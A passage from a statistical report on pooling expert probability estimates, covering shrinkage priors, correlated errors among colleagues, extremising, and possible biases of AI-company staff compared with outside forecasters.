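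This protection does little for the eight employees. The 74% applies when shrinkage is very heavy. At 38% shrinkage, the ordinary interval's worst-case coverage is still about 94% if A is known, and the robust interval is only about 7% longer. The method guards against assuming the wrong shape of distribution, but the main problem in a small panel is that A is unknown. Armstrong and colleagues prove their guarantee only as the number of units grows without limit, although they add adjustments for small samples and test them in simulations.

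The methods differ most when the ordinary estimate is zero. The next table shows the shrinkage for the same eight answers with σ² at 0.6 and at 1.6, which is just above their sample variance.

| Method | σ² = 0.6 | σ² = 1.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum marginal likelihood | 43% | 100% |
| Variance floor of 2σ²/N | 43% | 80% |
| Penalised likelihood | 35% | 69% |
| Morris's formula | 27% | 52% |

When σ² is 1.6, maximum marginal likelihood gives an estimate of 11.4% for the person who said 50%, with no stated uncertainty. Morris's formulas give 25%, with a one-standard-deviation range of 11% to 49%.

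### Giving the variance its own prior

Full hierarchical Bayes accounts for the uncertainty in A. The analyst works out the result for every possible value of A, then averages the results, weighting each by how plausible that value is given the answers. Zero no longer determines the result because it is only one of the values in the average.

The difficulty is choosing a prior for A. Many analysts used to choose an inverse-gamma distribution, partly because it makes the calculations easy. Gelman (2006), in *Prior distributions for variance parameters in hierarchical models*, shows that versions meant to be uninformative can cause serious problems. One is that the result depends on which version the analyst picks. For the eight employees, setting both parameters of the inverse-gamma to 0.001 gives a probability of about 14% that the standard deviation of settled opinions is below 0.25, which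 would mean the panel nearly agrees. Setting both to 0.000001 raises that probability to about 30%, even though both priors are supposed to express ignorance.

Gelman recommends a flat prior on the standard deviation, √A, instead of on the variance. When there are few groups, he suggests a half-t prior, the positive half of a Student's t distribution, which makes very large values less likely. Polson and Scott (2012), in *On the Half-Cauchy Prior for a Global Scale Parameter*, argue for the half-Cauchy (the half-t with one degree of freedom) as the default wherever the analysis needs a prior that adds up to one. In the simulations of *Selection of inverse gamma and half-t priors for hierarchical models* (2021), half-t priors gave less biased estimates of the standard deviation than inverse-gamma priors in most settings, but the inverse-gamma priors gave shorter intervals with generally similar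 coverage.

The next table shows results for the eight answers under three of these priors, with σ² fixed at 0.6 and a flat prior on M. The half-Cauchy prior has a scale of 1, so before seeing any answers the analyst considers √A equally likely to be above or below 1.

| Treatment of A | Average shrinkage | 95% interval, panel mean | 95% range, one more colleague |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed at 0.99 | 38% | 5% to 24% | 1.8% to 47% |
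| Half-Cauchy prior on √A | 46% | 5% to 25% | 1.1% to 59% |
| Flat prior on √A | 36% | 4% to 28% | 0.6% to 73% |
| Flat prior on A | 27% | 3% to 33% | 0.3% to 85% |

The last column matters most for a panel that answers one question, because it gives the range of the pooled prior. When the analyst accounts for uncertainty in M and A, the upper end of that range rises from 47% to at least 59%.

How far it rises depends on the prior for A, and eight answers are too few to decide between the three priors. The half-Cauchy gives the narrowest of the Bayesian ranges because it gives huge disagreements little probability. That seems reasonable for colleagues who have seen the same evidence, since a √A of 3 would mean that people's odds typically differ from the centre by a factor of 20. An analyst who prefers this prior should still publish the result under a flat prior on √A, so that readers can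 see how much the assumption affects the result.

### Is a fitted prior a prior at all?

Some Bayesians reject fitted priors. Dennis Lindley objected that empirical Bayes uses the data twice. He held that a prior should describe what somebody believed before seeing the answers, which a distribution fitted to those answers cannot do. The consistent approach is full hierarchical Bayes, which means stating beliefs about M and A in advance and then updating them with the answers.

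Defenders such as Bradley Efron judge the method by its performance. Stein's theorem holds even if the true values aren't random draws from a distribution, so nobody has to believe in the prior to benefit from shrinkage. Armstrong and colleagues cite Efron on accepting worse estimates for some units in return for better ones on average, and argue that intervals should likewise be right on average across units.

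This defence is convincing for batting averages or hundreds of hospitals. It is much weaker for eight employees answering one question, because the useful result there is the fitted prior, and a low total error across the eight doesn't guarantee that the prior is right. Lindley's side therefore has the better practical argument for a small panel, even if one doesn't share his view of what a prior is.

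With enough data, the disagreement loses most of its practical importance. Petrone, Rousseau and Scricciolo (2012), in *Bayes and empirical Bayes*, prove that, as people had long expected, the Bayesian and empirical Bayes posteriors become practically indistinguishable as data accumulate, under certain conditions. They also show that, under regularity conditions, empirical Bayes eventually selects the hyperparameter value whose prior most favours the truth. The penalised estimate of Chung and colleagues likewise approaches the maximum-likelihood estimate as the number of groups increases. These results all concern limits, so they don't guarantee anything for eight people.

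*3 new priors you can't do without*, a post on Gelman's blog, recommends an informative prior because almost any prior will do with enough groups, but real problems rarely have enough. A workable rule for expert panels is to use the full model whenever there are fewer than about 20 people, and at any size if the estimate of A is zero. The figure of 20 is a judgement. At that size the total variance is still uncertain by a factor of almost four, and the full calculation takes only seconds. Between 20 and 50 people, the analyst can fit both models and publish the full one if the two models' ranges for one more colleague differ enough to affect a decision. In larger panels the plain fit is usually adequate.

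With two or three units, even the full model mostly returns the prior the analyst chose for A. For the surveys of Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview, publishing the two counts side by side, with an interval for each, would be better than pooling them.

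## Allowing for correlated errors

All the intervals so far for the eight employees assume that their errors are independent, so that one person underestimating a model is no reason to suspect that the others have too. Colleagues at one company are unlikely to make independent errors, and dropping the assumption can widen the interval far more than any choice of prior for the between-expert variance did.

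### Why colleagues err together

Employees of one developer read the same internal reports and benchmark results, and hear each other's opinions in meetings. Many also learned the subject from the same courses and papers. If a benchmark misses a skill that matters, everyone who relies on it will make the same mistake. Shared incentives, which the next section covers, can also bias their estimates in the same direction.

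Broomell and Budescu (2009), in *Why Are Experts Correlated?*, built a model of how much two people's answers should correlate. Both people see the same m pieces of evidence. Each takes a weighted average of them, with weights that add up to one, and some random noise enters the answer. If the two people are equally noisy and equally selective, the correlation between their answers is

[q + (1 − q)((m − 1)ts² + 1/m)] / {[q + (1 − q)((m − 1)s² + 1/m)](1 + δ)}.

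Here q is the correlation between the pieces of evidence, s² is the variance of one person's weights, t is the correlation between the two people's weights, and δ is the noise variance divided by the variance of a noise-free answer.

Suppose two employees see the same five test results, and each pair of results has a correlation of 0.5. Each employee gives the test they trust most five times the weight of the one they trust least, but their rankings of the tests are unrelated. If δ is 1/9, their answers have a correlation of 0.87. Identical rankings would give 0.90, so disagreeing about which tests matter lowers the correlation only slightly. Even if the five results were uncorrelated, their answers would have a correlation of 0.74, because both are averages of the same five numbers.

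Broomell and Budescu tested the model on 16 fantasy-baseball players, who estimated the value of unnamed professionals from a few statistics. One group saw four batting statistics with an average correlation of 0.49, and its members' estimates had an average correlation of 0.77. Another group saw four with an average correlation of 0.74, and its members' estimates had an average correlation of 0.88. The model had predicted 0.85 and 0.92 for the estimates. The groups were tiny, but the results support the model's main lesson that agreement usually depends more on the evidence than on how people weigh it. A developer that wants more varied errors will therefore gain much more from people with different evidence than from people with different opinions about the same evidence.

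### How strongly experts' errors correlate

Two people's answers can correlate because both are right. Broomell and Budescu cite correlations of 0.60 among managers and sales staff forecasting advertising in *Time* magazine, and of 0.84 to 0.97 in sports forecasting. But good forecasters would agree that a strong team will beat a weak one, so a high correlation between forecasts doesn't mean that the forecasters share mistakes. To measure shared error, the analyst needs to compare the answers with the truth.

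In *Wisdom or Madness*, Cooke (2025) did this for 40 panels, with 698 experts and 586 questions whose answers the organisers already knew or later learned. For each question, Cooke recorded where the true value fell in each expert's probability distribution. A true value near the top of the distribution meant the expert had guessed low. Across questions, the average correlation between experts on this measure was 0.39. The experts were much less alike in whether their 90% ranges contained the truth.

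Cooke also found that agreement is not a reliable sign of accuracy. In panels that were accurate overall, the experts whose ranges contained or missed the true value on the same questions as everyone else's tended to be more accurate than the rest, but in inaccurate panels they tended to be less accurate. An analyst with only one question, whose answer is still unknown, can't tell which kind of panel they have.

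Other estimates are higher. Wilson (2017), in *An investigation of dependence in expert judgement studies with multiple experts*, examined every study then in the Delft University of Technology database. Correlation between experts was more common than correlation between one expert's answers to different questions, and where it was present, models that allowed for it gave better forecasts. Williams, Wilson and Wilson (2020), in *A Comparison of Prior Elicitation Aggregation using the Classical Method and SHELF*, report that 93% of the studies Wilson tested had correlations between experts of 0.67 or more. They don't say whether this is for the average pair of experts in each study or only the most similar pair, which could explain the difference from Cooke's figure.

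Williams and colleagues also measured the errors of three neurologists on ten seed questions about motor neurone disease. The neurologists' errors had pairwise correlations of 0.68, −0.02 and −0.63. Some of this variation is probably due to chance, because with ten questions a measured correlation of 0.68 is compatible with a true correlation from about 0.1 to 0.9.

No figure from these studies transfers directly to a panel of lab staff. Cooke's panels were made up of scientists who had similar training and often knew each other. Lab employees also share an employer and a set of internal documents, so the correlation between their errors may well be higher than 0.39. A reasonable starting guess is 0.5.

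### The effective number of experts

Let v be the variance of one person's total error, and let r be the correlation between any two people's errors. The sum of N errors has variance Nv + N(N − 1)rv, since there are N(N − 1) ordered pairs and each adds a covariance of rv. Dividing by N² gives the error variance of the panel's average:

v[1 + (N − 1)r]/N.

The average of n independent experts would have an error variance of v/n. Setting the two equal and solving for n gives the effective number of experts,

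n = N/(1 + (N − 1)r).

Clemen and Winkler derived this formula in 1985 by finding how many independent experts would give a decision-maker the same posterior variance as the correlated panel. When r is 0, n equals N, and when r is 1, n is 1 however many people answer. For values of r in between, n approaches 1/r as N grows but never reaches it, so a panel with a correlation of 0.5 is equivalent to fewer than two independent experts, whatever its size.

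The ceiling comes from the shared error variance, κ², which equals rv and doesn't fall as the panel grows. *Dealing with Expert Bias in Collective Decision-Making* (2021) describes it as a constant loss to the decision-maker caused by correlation. The rest of v, (1 − r)v, is the spread of the answers, A + σ².

For the eight employees with r at 0.5, the effective number is 8/4.5, or about 1.8. The sample variance of 1.59 also underestimates v, because a shared error moves all the answers together. It measures only the individual part of the error, (1 − r)v, so the total error variance v is twice as large, at 3.18. The error variance of the average is then 3.18/1.78, or 1.79, and the standard error rises from 0.45 to 1.34. The 95% interval around 11.4% widens from 5%–24% to about 1%–64%.

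Reducing the number of experts but leaving the variance at 1.59 would give an interval of 2% to 45%, which is still much too narrow. The interval of 1% to 64% is still calculated as if the variance were known. Using the multiplier of 2.36 for eight people widens it to 0.5% to 75%.

The next table gives the effective number for other correlations and panel sizes. To isolate the effect of the correlation, all the intervals assume the same average and sample variance and use the multiplier of 1.96.

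| r | 8 people | 16 people | 100 people | Ceiling | 95% interval, 8 people | 95% interval, 100 people |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 | 16 | 100 | none | 5% to 24% | 9% to 14% |
| 0.1 | 4.7 | 6.4 | 9.2 | 10 | 4% to 30% | 5% to 23% |
| 0.2 | 3.3 | 4.0 | 4.8 | 5 | 3% to 37% | 4% to 31% |
| 0.4 | 2.1 | 2.3 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 1.4% to 54% | 1.7% to 50% |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 1.9 | 2.0 | 2 | 0.9% to 64% | 1.1% to 61% |
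| 0.8 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.25 | 0.1% to 95% | 0.1% to 95% |

At a correlation of 0.5, recruiting 92 more colleagues lowers the top of the interval only from 64% to 61%. Adding two outsiders would help more if they are as accurate as the staff and their errors have a correlation of 0.5 with each other but are independent of the staff's. The two would then be equivalent to 1.3 independent experts, which brings the total to 3.1. To get the full benefit, the analyst has to average each group separately and give the outsiders' average a weight of about 43%. A plain average of all ten people would be equivalent to only 2.6 independent experts. But outsiders who have read only the developer's own reports won't be independent of the staff, and those with no access to the model may be less accurate.

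### Why some experts can get negative weights

So far, every employee has had the same error variance, so equal weights are the best choice and the centre stays at 11.4% whatever r is. In Winkler's 1981 model, each expert can have a different error variance and each pair a different correlation. The errors follow a joint normal distribution, and if the decision-maker starts with no opinion about the truth, the pooled estimate is a weighted average of the answers. With two experts whose errors have standard deviations s₁ and s₂, the weight on the second is

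(s₁² − rs₁s₂)/(s₁² + s₂² − 2rs₁s₂).

Suppose the first employee knows the model well, so s₁ is 1, and the second has barely used it, so s₂ is 2. If their errors are independent, the second answer gets a weight of 20%. At r = 0.5 its weight is zero, and at r = 0.8 it is −33%, while the first answer's weight rises to 133%.

A negative weight can make sense. When r is 0.8, the second person's error is on average 1.6 times the first person's and in the same direction. If the first says 10% and the second says 30%, the higher second answer suggests that the shared error has raised both answers. The best estimate is therefore 6.6%, which is lower than either answer. With independent errors, it would be 12.7%.

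In theory, strong correlation can be useful. At r = 0.8 the pooled estimate is as precise as it would be with independent errors, whereas at r = 0.5 the second person's answer adds nothing. But the analyst has to know r to get this benefit. If the errors are actually independent, using the weights for r = 0.8 (133% and −33%) gives an error variance of 2.2, more than twice that of the first person's answer alone.

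A panel of eight would require estimates of eight variances and 28 correlations. *A Heuristic for Combining Correlated Experts When There Are Few Data* suggests that errors in these estimates may explain why simple methods, which assume equal skill or independence, often do better when there are few past forecasts. Kahn (2012), in *A Generative Bayesian Model for Aggregating Experts' Probabilities*, notes that estimated weights are sensitive when the experts' forecasts are nearly collinear, meaning that some can almost be predicted from the others. For a staff panel, it is safer to keep equal weights and use a single correlation, r, for every pair, so that r affects only the width of the interval.

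### Estimating the correlation

The analyst can't detect a shared error from the answers to a single question, so they need a set of questions with known answers to estimate r.

Suppose the eight employees forecast a new model's scores on 20 benchmarks. The scores are percentages, so the analyst can convert both forecasts and results to log-odds and calculate two averages over the 20 questions. W is the average sample variance of the eight forecasts, and P is the average squared error of the panel's mean. The individual errors contribute W/N to P, so the rest of P is an estimate of the shared error variance:

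κ² = P − W/N, and r = κ²/(κ² + W).

If W is 1.59 and P is 1.0, then κ² is 0.80 and r is about 0.34. With 20 independent questions, the 95% interval for r would be about 0.2 to 0.54, so the panel of eight could be worth between 1.7 and 3.4 independent experts.

Yes/no questions require a different method, because nobody observes the true probability of a single event. Kahn divides past events into those that happened and those that didn't, then measures how the experts' log-odds vary together within each set. In *Bayesian combination of correlated subjective probability estimates*, Trick, Jäkel and Rothkopf (2026) give each forecaster a skill level and each question a difficulty level. A difficult question tends to mislead many people at once, which makes their answers correlate. On 180 questions answered by 85 people, this model had a better Brier score than related models, including ones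 that assumed independence, which were overconfident.

Seed questions can also depend on each other. If the new model is much better than anyone expected, the employees will probably underestimate most of its 20 scores. Calleo (2026), in *Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model*, estimated that 18 to 21 seed questions in three social-science studies contained only as much information as 11 to 13 independent ones. If the 20 benchmark questions contained as much information as 12 independent ones, the interval for r would widen to about 0.17 to 0.61.

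Adding more benchmarks for the same model may not help much. Calleo shows that when experts give 5%, 50% and 95% quantiles, as is usual, and the correlation between all the seed questions is at least 0.25, any number of these questions is worth at most about 15 independent ones. Forecasts about several models, made at different times, are therefore more useful than forecasts of many scores for one release.

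Grouping experts by their answers to seed questions avoids having to estimate a correlation for every pair. Hartley and French tested their grouping method on studies from the Delft database in *Bayesian Modelling of Dependence Between Experts* (2021). The method gave medians similar to those of the classical method, but its ranges were wider and contained the true value at a rate closer to the stated one. Grouping can't help if all the employees end up in one group.

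A developer with no suitable seed questions has to assume a value for r. It should publish the interval at several values, such as 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8, and explain which it finds most plausible. Readers can then see whether a decision would change across these values, and so whether it depends on an assumption about the staff that can't be tested from their answers.

### When the pooled probability should move further than the average

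A panel's average can also be too cautious, which calls for the opposite correction. Suppose two employees both start with a 10% probability that a model has crossed a threshold. Each runs a different test and gets a result that is three times as likely if the model has crossed it. Each now estimates 25%, so the average is also 25%. But if the tests are independent, the two results together raise the odds from 1:9 to 9:9, a probability of 50%. If both employees had seen the same test result, 25% would be correct.

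Moving a pooled probability further in this way is called extremising. Satopää and colleagues did this when they rescaled their pooled forecasts to fit the outcomes of geopolitical events, because the forecasters' average was too close to 50%. In Kahn's model, the size of the correction depends on the effective number of experts. If the experts are calibrated, equally informative and start from the same log-odds L₀, the pooled log-odds are

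L₀ + n(z̄ − L₀), where n = N/(1 + (N − 1)r).

Here z̄ is the average of the experts' log-odds, and r, which measures how much their evidence overlaps, is the correlation between their log-odds among events with the same outcome. If all the experts have the same evidence, r is 1 and the average needs no correction. If their evidence is independent, r is 0 and the analyst should add together all N experts' movements away from the starting point.

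The direction of the correction depends on where the experts started. If the eight employees started at 50% and r is 0.5, the formula moves their pooled estimate from 11.4% down to 2.5%. If they started at 5%, it moves the pooled estimate up to about 20%, because the evidence has raised their estimates. Moving every pooled estimate away from 50% is therefore right only if the experts started at 50%.

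In Kahn's simulations with up to ten experts, a rule that assumed independence matched the full model when the correlation r was 0, but its scores fell steeply as r and the number of experts rose. Simple averages did poorly when r was low but about as well as the full model when r reached 0.5.

Members of a lab panel are usually like the two employees who saw the same test result. Most of them rely on the same reports, and little of their evidence is held by only one person, such as what someone learned from a week of using the model on an unusual project. The default should therefore be not to extremise, especially because a developer asking about one threshold has no past outcomes from which to choose the size of the correction.

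If staff do have separate evidence, the developer can ask them for it. Babic, Gaba and colleagues (2025), in *Resolute and Correlated Bayesians*, argue that combining probabilities alone ignores the evidence behind them, because different sets of evidence can lead to the same group probability. The two answers of 25%, for example, could come from one shared test or two separate ones, and a survey that asked employees to list the tests they had seen would show which. The employees could then exchange results and answer again. Extremising their new answers would count the same evidence twice.

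### AI evaluators on the panel

A developer could add AI evaluators to the panel. These are language models that read the test reports and give probabilities. Ten runs of one model share the same training and input, and differ only because the model generates its answers partly at random, so they don't count as ten independent experts. If their errors have a correlation of 0.9, the ten runs give as much information as 1.1 independent experts.

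Differences between the model's ten runs correspond to within-expert variance, so the analyst should average the runs first and enter the result as one panel member. Entering the runs separately alongside the eight employees would give a single model 10 of the 18 answers, or 56% of the weight.

Evaluators built on different models may share errors, because developers often train models on similar text and with similar methods. They may also share errors with the staff if both draw on the same reports. The analyst can check by giving both groups the same seed questions and measuring how errors correlate within each group and between them. The seed questions need answers that the models couldn't have seen in training, because memorised answers would make the models' errors look smaller than they are.

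*Bayesian Inference for Correlated Human Experts and Classifiers* (Kelly, Boyd and colleagues, 2025) describes a related way to combine human judgements with those of AI systems that sort items into categories. The method models the correlation between the human experts and uses simulation to estimate how useful it would be to ask one more of them. It is designed to predict categories, so a developer would need to adapt it for one-off probabilities. But the principle also applies to a mixed panel, where another answer is worth collecting only if it adds information to the existing ones.

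## Checking for differences in access and shared employer incentives

Using one correlation for every pair of colleagues treats them all alike and widens the interval without moving its centre. This is reasonable if the staff are exchangeable and the analyst doesn't know the direction of any shared bias. The analyst can check exchangeability by looking at who had access to what inside the company, but has to compare the staff with people outside it to detect a shared bias.

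### Putting access into the prior mean

If the analyst expects people's roles, their hours with the model or the unpublished results they have seen to affect their answers, the prior mean can include those differences. With xᵢ equal to 1 for a heavy user of the model and 0 for anyone else, the prior for employee i becomes

μᵢ ~ N(M + βxᵢ, A),

where β is the average difference in log-odds between heavy users and light users.

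Suppose four of the eight employees have used the model for more than 50 hours and answered 5%, 20%, 30% and 50%, while the four lighter users answered 2%, 5%, 10% and 10%. The mean log-odds are −1.29 (21.5%) for heavy users and −2.81 (5.7%) for light users, so β is about 1.5. The squared distances from the two group means add up to 6.55. Dividing by 6 (eight answers minus two means) gives 1.09, and subtracting the within-expert variance of 0.6 leaves 0.49 for A. This is half the earlier estimate of 0.99, so hours of use account for about half of what looked like personal disagreement.

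Two people said 5%, and the original fit moved both of them to 6.9%. The new fit moves the heavy user to 11.5% and the light user to 5.4%, because it pulls each answer towards those of people with similar experience. The estimate for the person who said 50% hardly changes, from 32% to 33%, because shrinkage is stronger but pulls towards 21.5% instead of 11.4%.

With four people in each group, the 95% interval for β runs from −0.3 to 3.3, so the difference could be due to chance. With only eight answers, an analyst who also tries role, seniority and team will probably find a characteristic that seems to matter. It is safer to choose one characteristic before seeing the answers and to give β a prior centred on zero. Satopää and colleagues sorted their forecasters by self-reported expertise before fitting a bias multiplier for each group, but they had far more data.

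The fitted prior now has two centres, and the analyst has to decide which one to use. If heavy users learned what the model can do from their extra hours with it, 21.5% is the better estimate. If they use the model heavily because it already impressed them, their higher answers are weaker evidence about the model. A developer could test which explanation is right by giving a random sample of light users a week with the model and asking them again.

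### When one person disagrees

A lone high estimate may come from the only person who has seen an important test result. Suppose all eight employees start with a 5% probability that the model has crossed the threshold, and one of them gets a test result that is 20 times as likely if it has as if it hasn't. That person's odds rise from 1:19 to 20:19, a probability of 51%. The other seven haven't heard about the test and still say 5%.

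The panel's mean log-odds now convert to 7.1%. With σ² at 0.6, the estimate of A is 0.52, and shrinkage lowers the tester's answer from 51% to 21%. But if the tester showed the result to everyone and they all read it the same way, all eight would say 51%. Shrinkage discards most of the panel's best evidence because the two-level model has no term for evidence that only one person holds.

Efron and Morris's cap on shrinkage, devised for players like Clemente, would help a little. Limiting how far each estimate moves to one standard deviation of the noise leaves the tester's estimate at 33%. But the centre of the prior is still 7.1%, and the centre matters more than any one person's estimate when the panel answers only one question.

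The person who disagrees may have misread the question or trusted a faulty test. The analyst should therefore ask everybody for their reasons before pooling, since following up only on the unusual answers creates another bias. If one person has new evidence, the panel should see it and answer again. If the evidence is too sensitive to circulate, the analyst has to judge how good it is. An analyst who thinks the test is equally likely to be sound or worthless should average 51% and 5%, which gives 28%.

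If people still disagree after seeing the same evidence, the developer should publish the dissenting answer and the reasons for it beside the pooled one. A reader who sees only "7.1%" can't tell whether the other seven people considered the eighth person's argument and rejected it, or never heard it.

### Why a company's staff may lean the same way

Employees of AI companies may lean in one direction because of their incentives, the kind of people who take the job, or knowledge that outsiders don't have. All of these explanations came up when Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026). Most of the interviewees from leading AI companies saw a fairly clear path to automating AI research, while the academics' views varied more and several saw major obstacles.

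Sceptical interviewees pointed out that the companies have a reason to exaggerate because they depend on investors. Some company researchers mentioned selection, saying that "deep believers" often leave academia to join the companies. A researcher who had worked at one described the effect of seeing first-hand that objections to rapid progress turned out to be false.

The academics also faced pressures. One said that anybody who raised the idea of an intelligence explosion risked being "derided for being a bit of a crackpot". The gap between company staff and academics therefore doesn't measure the companies' bias, because either group could be wrong. The sample was also small and not random, as only 25 of the 182 people Field and colleagues invited took part.

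If lab staff's estimates differ from outsiders' because of incentives or selection, an analyst should correct for that bias, but if they differ because the staff know more, outsiders should move their estimates towards the staff's.

| Possible cause | Comparison that would help to detect it |
|---|---|
| Incentives | Staff answers when a release depends on them, and when nothing does |
| Selection | New recruits' answers on their first day, and those of similar people who took other jobs |
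| Private information | Outsiders' answers before and after they receive the same access as staff |

Suppose outside reviewers put the chance that a model has crossed a threshold at 30%, then lower it to 15% after a month with the model and its test results. The staff's pooled estimate is 11.4%. In log-odds, the gap between reviewers and staff falls from 1.20 to 0.32, so the difference in access seems to explain about three quarters of it. The rest could come from the staff's incentives, from selection or from the reviewers' own leanings. This calculation assumes that the reviewers learned from the evidence and didn't just defer to the employees who briefed them.

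Former employees are an imperfect comparison group. They no longer depend on the company for a salary, but their information is out of date, they may still own shares, and some of them left because they disagreed with the company. The four former company researchers in the interviews had mixed views.

### Which way the staff might lean

Employees may overstate a model's abilities because they are proud of their work, enjoy using the model or want to impress customers and investors. They may understate them when a high estimate would trigger expensive precautions. For example, Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) reports that OpenAI announced its Astra model had reached a "critical" cybersecurity threshold, and that it would at first let only trusted testers use the model's strongest capabilities in that area. OpenAI and Anthropic were both preparing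 to sell shares to the public at the time, so an employee with shares in either company would have had a financial reason to hope that a model fell short of such a threshold. OpenAI still announced that its model had reached the threshold, so this incentive doesn't always lead to a low estimate.

The same employee might be biased in opposite directions on two questions in one form. Employees have an incentive to overstate how much AI speeds up their work, but to understate the model's abilities when asked whether it has crossed a threshold. An analyst therefore can't estimate the bias on one question and apply it to the other.

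Some employees may lean the opposite way from their employer. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), published by Axios in November, reported that many staff no longer believed their companies' strongest internal models could be safely released. Mills had more than two dozen sources familiar with the internal debates. Some insiders thought the problems were fixable, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models. Employees also told Mills they feared executives would put profits ahead of safety. OpenAI responded that its new safety requirements could slow releases. Anthropic said that keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe, and that it might slow down or hold back even if doing so hurt its own interests.

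This is good evidence that employees don't simply repeat the company's position, but it doesn't show how common the fears are. People who talk to journalists are not a random sample of staff, and "many" doesn't specify what share of staff is meant. An employee who wants the company to slow down also has a reason to give a high probability that a model is dangerous, so disagreement with management can bias estimates in the opposite direction from a financial interest in the share price.

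On some questions, staff and management agree. Fortune (2026) reported that in July 2026 more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed a statement asking the US government to help build the tools to slow AI development if that became necessary. The signatories included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) described a former Anthropic researcher's public warning in September, which came a day after one from Pachocki, as the latest in a series from within the industry. Employees who publicly express alarm may therefore be agreeing with their leaders, and an analyst shouldn't assume that their errors are independent.

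### A survey that included the evaluators themselves

People outside the big AI companies can also share a bias. Between February and April 2026, METR surveyed 349 technical workers about what they gained from AI tools. The respondents included 129 academics and PhD students, 87 software engineers, 71 researchers, and 48 founders and managers. METR found them mainly through the code-sharing site GitHub, academic directories, its own staff and their contacts, and social media. About 2% of the people it emailed responded.

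METR distinguished the speed of people's work from its value, because AI makes it easy to quickly do things that weren't worth doing before. The median respondent reported working three times as fast. On three differently worded questions about value, the medians ranged from 1.4 to 2 times. When METR asked one of these questions about several dates, the medians were 1.3 for March 2025 and 2 for March 2026, with a forecast of 2.5 for March 2027.

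There is evidence that these answers are too high. In METR's earlier randomised trial, developers overestimated AI's effect on the time they spent by an average of 40 percentage points. METR also examined seven respondents who claimed at least a tenfold gain in value on two or more questions. It was confident that two of them, whose public work it could see, were overstating the gain. It was suspicious of two others and had too little information about another two. It believed the seventh had AI agents doing an impressive amount of work, but suspected that the gain was in speed or quantity rather than value.

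METR's own employees reported the smallest gains in value of any subgroup. METR offered four possible explanations. Its staff may know about the earlier trial and correct their estimates towards the truth, or correct them too far. They may also do different kinds of work, or be less able to switch to the tasks where AI helps most. METR weakly favoured the explanation that its staff were more accurate, though it may not be neutral about its own employees.

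Different response rates might also explain why METR's staff gave lower answers than the strangers it emailed. The staff and their contacts were far more likely to respond than the strangers were. If people who get a lot out of AI are especially keen to complete a long survey about it, the strangers' answers would be too high overall, even if each one were honest and accurate. METR acknowledged that its respondents might have unusual views on AI, but didn't connect this with its staff's low answers.

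To narrow down the explanations, METR could show the results of its trial to a random half of the respondents in its next survey. If that half's estimates fell to the level of METR's staff, familiarity with the trial would probably explain the gap. METR would have to measure the respondents' actual output to find out whether the lower estimates were more accurate.

The survey can't show how skewed the estimates from employees of the big AI companies are, because METR didn't report them as a separate group. METR wants to repeat the survey inside those companies, and recommends asking managers or productivity researchers how much their colleagues gain from AI. Managers may see the results more clearly than the people doing the work, but they may also have more at stake when judging whether a model has reached a capability threshold.

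### Industry staff compared with outsiders

Panels that include both industry staff and outsiders offer a more direct comparison. The largest recent one is the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which the Forecasting Research Institute started in 2025. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes its first three surveys of 339 experts. The paper compares computer scientists, economists, industry professionals and policy professionals, two groups at a time, on every forecast where a higher or lower answer clearly meant more AI progress. Only 32 of the 408 comparisons (7.8%) showed a statistically significant difference, and chance alone would produce about 20.

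The experts also mostly agreed with superforecasters, people with a record of exceptionally accurate predictions. The two groups did not differ significantly on 69% of forecasts, while superforecasters expected less progress on 26% and more on 4%. Some disagreements were large. The median expert thought that autonomous vehicles would provide 20% of US ride-hailing trips in 2030, compared with 8% for the median superforecaster. But superforecasters expected AI-discovered drugs to bring in 45% of sales from recently approved drugs by 2040, while experts expected 25%.

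The forecasts of AI company leaders were much further from the rest. They predicted human-level or superhuman AI between 2026 and 2029, whereas the average expert gave a 23% chance to the panel's "rapid" progress scenario by 2030. An analyst who inferred the views of company staff from their chief executives' statements would therefore overestimate the difference between industry professionals and everyone else.

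In *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) also found that differences between groups were small compared with the disagreement within each group. Their sample included 69 economists, 27 AI industry professionals, 25 AI policy professionals and 38 superforecasters. The groups differed most when asked to assume rapid AI progress. Under that assumption, the median forecast for annual US economic growth in the late 2040s was 3.5% among economists, 4.0% among superforecasters and 5.3% among the industry and policy professionals combined.

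Samples of this size could easily miss a difference large enough to matter. The middle half of the industry and policy professionals gave the "slow" scenario a probability between 16.5% and 60%, which implies a standard deviation of about 1.5 in log-odds. If economists vary as much, the difference between 27 industry professionals and 69 economists has a standard error of 0.34. A true difference of 0.67, roughly a doubling of the odds, would be statistically significant only about half the time. Selection may also have affected the results, since only about 3% of the experts Karger and colleagues contacted completed the survey.

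Outsiders don't provide a fixed standard either. In LEAP's eighth survey, in April and May 2026, superforecasters expected slightly faster progress than experts did on some questions. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, the median superforecaster expected AI to complete eight-hour software tasks with 80% success by 2028, and the median expert by 2030. For artificial general intelligence, the median year was 2047 among superforecasters and 2050 among experts. A correction based on the 2025 surveys, when superforecasters tended to expect less progress than experts, could have shifted estimates in the wrong direction on these questions.

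Groups can also agree and all be wrong. In 2025 the median LEAP expert gave AI a 10% chance of solving, or substantially helping to solve, one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems by the end of 2027. Superforecasters and the public gave similar answers. In 2026, as Mills notes, an Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased version of the company's model Claude to present a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, one of the seven problems. Events that a well-calibrated panel gives a 10% chance will sometimes happen, so this one case proves little about calibration. But if the forecasts were wrong, comparing the groups would not have shown it, because their answers were so similar.

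The forecasts about coding are a more measurable example of understatement. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, experts predicted the best score on a set of hard programming problems. The median forecast was 14% for 2026 and 33% for the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed in December 2025. The panel greatly underestimated progress, even though its members were experts and had no obvious motive to understate it.

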